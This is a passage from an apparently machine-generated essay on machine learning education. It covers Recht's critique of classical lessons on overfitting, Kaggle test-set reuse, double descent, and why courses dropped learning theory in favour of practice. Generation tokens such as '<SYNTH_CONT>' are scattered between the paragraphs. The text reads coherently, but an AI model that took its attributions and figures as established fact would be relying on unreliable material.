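- Nor will a model with a very high capacity.
- Good test results require regularization.
- Some training errors can reduce the error on new data.
- Good prediction balances bias and variance.
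- Evaluating models on the same test set too many times leads to overfitting.

Recht calls all of this "terrible advice". He recommends collecting as much data as possible, setting some aside as a test set, finding many models that fit the rest perfectly and choosing the one with the lowest test error.

Good evidence supports Recht's view of test sets. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, a 2019 paper he co-wrote, covers more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors could check their scores repeatedly against one test set, while a second, used only once, decided the final ranking. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the first set. The old warning against reusing a test set is still correct in principle, as the majority vote of random classifiers showed, but competitors seldom seem to do anything so extreme.

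In *overfitting to theories of overfitting*, a Tildes forum discussion of the post, one reader asked why picking the model with the lowest test error isn't a way of fitting the test set. Picking a model this way does fit the test set, but the effect is small if the models are fixed before anyone looks at the test set. For 10,000 test examples, the 95% limit on the gap between test error and risk rises only from 2.3 percentage points for 1,000 models to about 3.0 for a million. Recht's advice therefore depends on a simple generalization bound, applied to the test set instead of the training set.

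Some of the other lessons are wrong only as universal rules. Regularization is not essential, but it helped considerably in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, and the bias–variance tradeoff holds for some methods. Another reader on the forum, who had taken machine learning courses, objected that teachers usually present the tradeoff as an illustration, not a rule. It warns beginners who assume that a closer fit is always better.

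Boston University's *Recap* (2026), from a September class, still teaches the old lesson about overfitting. Students review an example that fits a polynomial of degree k to some points. The training error reaches zero at k = 9, but the test error is lowest at k = 3. Students have to explain why the training error can never rise as k increases. The reason is that a polynomial of higher degree can always copy one of lower degree by setting the extra coefficients to zero.

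All of this is correct, and it teaches students why they shouldn't judge a model by its training error. But degree 9 is also the interpolation threshold, where, according to research on double descent, results should be especially bad. Students who see the curve only up to that point could easily conclude that larger models always do worse.

Recht warns that a model with a good test score can still fail on different data. In another extract quoted on Tildes, he describes AI models for radiology that failed when the X-ray machine changed, and models for detecting sepsis that failed at a different hospital. The traditional course agrees with him on this point, at least. The Boston class asks students for a case in which new data do not resemble the training data.

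### Why courses changed

Many teachers of deep learning say that theory gives practitioners little guidance. According to notes from a fall 2025 Princeton University course, convergence analyses with minimal assumptions give bounds "far from what one might observe in real life". The 2024 lectures from MIT OpenCourseWare cover the failures of classical generalization theory. A 2026 conference tutorial from the University of British Columbia discusses whether optimization theory is useless for practitioners. It quotes Recht as sceptical that such theory "helps us do anything", while the researcher James Martens considers it "still a bit relevant".

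This explains why a course like CS231n had no reason to spend lectures on bounds, but it doesn't explain the whole change. Ng dropped the proofs from his online course in 2011, a year before AlexNet, and much of that course covered linear models and support vector machines, to which the theory applies. The short undergraduate courses in the model syllabus had no learning theory either. Instructors were already leaving it out when they had little time or a broad audience.

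Students' lack of mathematics better explains those courses. The University of Virginia requires its electrical engineering students to take a machine learning course in their first or second year, before they have studied linear algebra or probability. Crockett explains that the faculty considered teaching students to use existing software as a "black box", but decided that students should understand how some methods work. Crockett began with nearest neighbours and k-means, a clustering method, because they require little more than a definition of distance. Students studied neural networks later, using existing libraries instead of programming the networks from scratch.

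Students' limited mathematics was the main constraint on what Crockett could teach, but it did not force the course to become purely practical. It is also a weak reason for leaving out the convergence theorem, whose proof requires only dot products and the expansion of a square. And it does not explain the change at universities where students have the mathematical background. The bachelor's courses that Darwish compared all had similar prerequisites, including probability, linear algebra and multivariable calculus.

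In *Teaching Machine Learning to Software Engineers*, Kahani and Jaskolka (2026) examined the required courses in five software engineering programmes and surveyed instructors. The courses covered basic probability and gradient descent fairly well, but not more advanced topics such as matrix decompositions and maximum likelihood (a standard way of fitting models to data). Students may still learn these topics in machine learning electives, which the study did not examine.

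Software made practice easier to teach because instructors could assign work that would once have taken too long or cost too much. By 2016, CS231n students could choose among several libraries that compute the slopes for backpropagation automatically. The course described in *Bridging Traditional Machine Learning and Large Language Models* (2025) runs entirely in Google Colab, which lets students run programs in a web browser without special hardware. Cho's course would have been impossible without coding assistants.

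But software did not force anyone to drop theory. The designers of the Colab course aimed to combine rigorous theory with practical exercises in every topic, and the Virginia faculty rejected a library-based course even though the libraries were available. The most practical courses probably could not have existed without easy-to-use software, but that does not explain why instructors chose to teach them.

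The most natural explanation for the shift is that students and employers wanted working systems, but the following evidence does not show that this demand caused instructors to cut theory. Four million people enrolled in Ng's course, though they may have done so because it was free and well taught, and they might have accepted a few proofs. Crockett writes that engineering departments are adding courses partly to meet the needs of industry. The instructors whom Kahani and Jaskolka surveyed strongly supported more teaching on how to monitor and maintain models in use.

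Some of the evidence points the other way. In *The Gap*, a 2020 article in The Gradient, the Stanford student Jupinder Parmar compared machine learning courses with what fellow students had needed in internships. One had spent eight weeks collecting and cleaning data before training anything, and another had used only logistic regression, a simple linear method. Parmar complained that courses supplied clean datasets and repeated the same material on linear classifiers and backpropagation. Parmar wanted more work with data, but also more theory about why a model suits a particular task. If this one student's account is typical, courses had moved towards training networks without giving employers what they most needed.

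The last explanation, that methods changed faster than courses could, fits some of the evidence about new tools. Northern Virginia Community College (2023) warns in its official course outline that some of the content may become obsolete. During Cho's course, two companies ended the free student plans that the class had relied on. Support vector machines remained in the CS229 description until 2025, long after deep networks had outperformed them on images.

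Yet the basic training methods have changed slowly. Stanford's *Syllabus and Course Schedule* for spring 2021 lists the Widrow–Hoff rule of 1960, under its other name, LMS, in the second lecture. Stanford's *Schedule* for CS231n in 2025 lists nearest neighbours and linear classifiers in the second lecture, as in 2016. The British Columbia tutorial reports that engineers who tried newer training methods in 2025 went back to AdamW, a 2017 version of gradient descent.

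How quickly a course changes also depends on who teaches it. *The Education-Innovation Gap*, a study of 1.7 million syllabuses in all fields, measured how far each was from current research. This gap varied greatly among courses in the same field at the same level, and instructors who were active researchers taught more recent knowledge. *Frontier Knowledge in College and Student Success*, Biasi and Ma's follow-up study of seven public universities in Texas, found that exposure to recent research raised students' grades, completion rates and earnings.

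The two studies suggest why double descent could appear in a Stanford lecture while other courses still taught the older curve, though neither study is specifically about machine learning. Recent research in that field includes new theory as well as new methods. The pace of change can explain outdated material, but not a preference for practice over proof. A course built on current software needs updating more often than one built on linear algebra, which is one of Belkin's reasons for preferring the mathematics.
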